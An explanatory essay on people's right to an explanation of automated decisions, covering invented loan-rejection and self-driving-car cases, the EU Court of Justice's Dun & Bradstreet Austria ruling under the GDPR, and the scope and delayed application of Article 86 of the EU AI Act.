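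Some psychological research describes making sense of an event as reconciling what happened with what one expected. People can revise their view of the event or their expectations. When they can do neither, the tension remains.

In one example, a small business owner with good accounts applies for a loan and an AI system rejects the application. The bank sends her a huge data file that she can't open. Its technical staff then show her many of the system's features and weightings, but they can't say how any detail of her application affected the result. In another version, the bank manager invites her in, goes through the application honestly and in detail, answers her objections and suggests other forms of credit. She still doesn't get the loan, but she leaves with an explanation she can accept and feels that the bank respected her.

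Better explanation methods could supply much of what the manager tells her. Rebera and colleagues doubt that such methods can supply the respect, which depends on who gives the explanation and how. Information would not be enough in their harder case either. A self-driving car hits a pedestrian because it calculates that braking would cause a worse crash, and the victim may understand the calculation perfectly and still find it unbearable to have been its subject.

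Their cases are invented, and they don't estimate how often such harm occurs. A more serious worry is that an account can bring relief without being true. Rebera and colleagues say that when a person is making sense of an event, the truth of an account matters less than whether it is coherent and fits the person's outlook. They also allow that the kind manager might reconcile the business owner to criteria that are in fact unfair. She would then feel better and lose a good reason to complain. A considerate conversation is worth having, but it is safe only if it gives the real reasons, so it adds to the need for a faithful explanation and can't replace one.

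### What European law accepts

The Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court, decided in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) what kind of explanation a person can demand when an automated system has scored them. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. CK asked for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, guarantees in such cases. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it supplied even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

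An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the agency owed her much more: the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. To let her check all this, the expert also wanted a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and why it produced its result. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it.

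Under the ruling, the full causal chain is not an adequate answer to the person affected, for much the same reason that researchers in explainable AI reject it. The words "actually applied" also rule out a merely comforting story. The judges didn't discuss heatmaps or stand-in models, but a company that offers a simplified model which only matches its system's outputs may have trouble showing that it has described the procedure it used.

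The Court of Justice also suggested that, for a credit profile like CK's, the national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A company can find this out by running its system again with altered data, without interpreting any hidden units. For an applicant with inputs (0, 0), changing either input alone would have changed the result under OR, while under AND both would have had to change. Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't capture this distinction at the white image. From this explanation, the applicant can tell which criteria to dispute, but not whether they are fair.

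Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court of Justice ruled that a company that considers information protected must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It also found that an Austrian rule was incompatible with the GDPR because it normally denied access whenever access would reveal a trade secret. The formula can therefore still be useful as evidence to people with the power and expertise to check the short explanation against it.

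The GDPR provision concerns decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader in one respect, because it also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung* (Stanciu, 2025) summarises the article as entitling the affected person to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation that uses the system must provide this explanation.

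Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies only to uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, recruitment and policing, and excludes safety components of critical infrastructure. Most medical devices are high-risk under a different annex, so a patient whose doctor relied on a network to read a mammogram will usually have no claim under it. The Article therefore does not cover many of the medical uses for which researchers have proposed heatmaps.

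The Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 has no separate starting date. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the main duties for those systems, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Since Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, it is unclear whether anyone can rely on it before then.

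Under the amended Act, a high-risk system put on the market before the new date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Someone refused a loan in 2029 by a private bank's older system may therefore have no right under Article 86. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, objects that this exemption rewards companies for releasing systems before the deadline.

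The right that CK won doesn't depend on any of these dates, but it could still change, because the European Commission has also proposed amendments to the GDPR. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating those changes after the AI Act amendment took effect.
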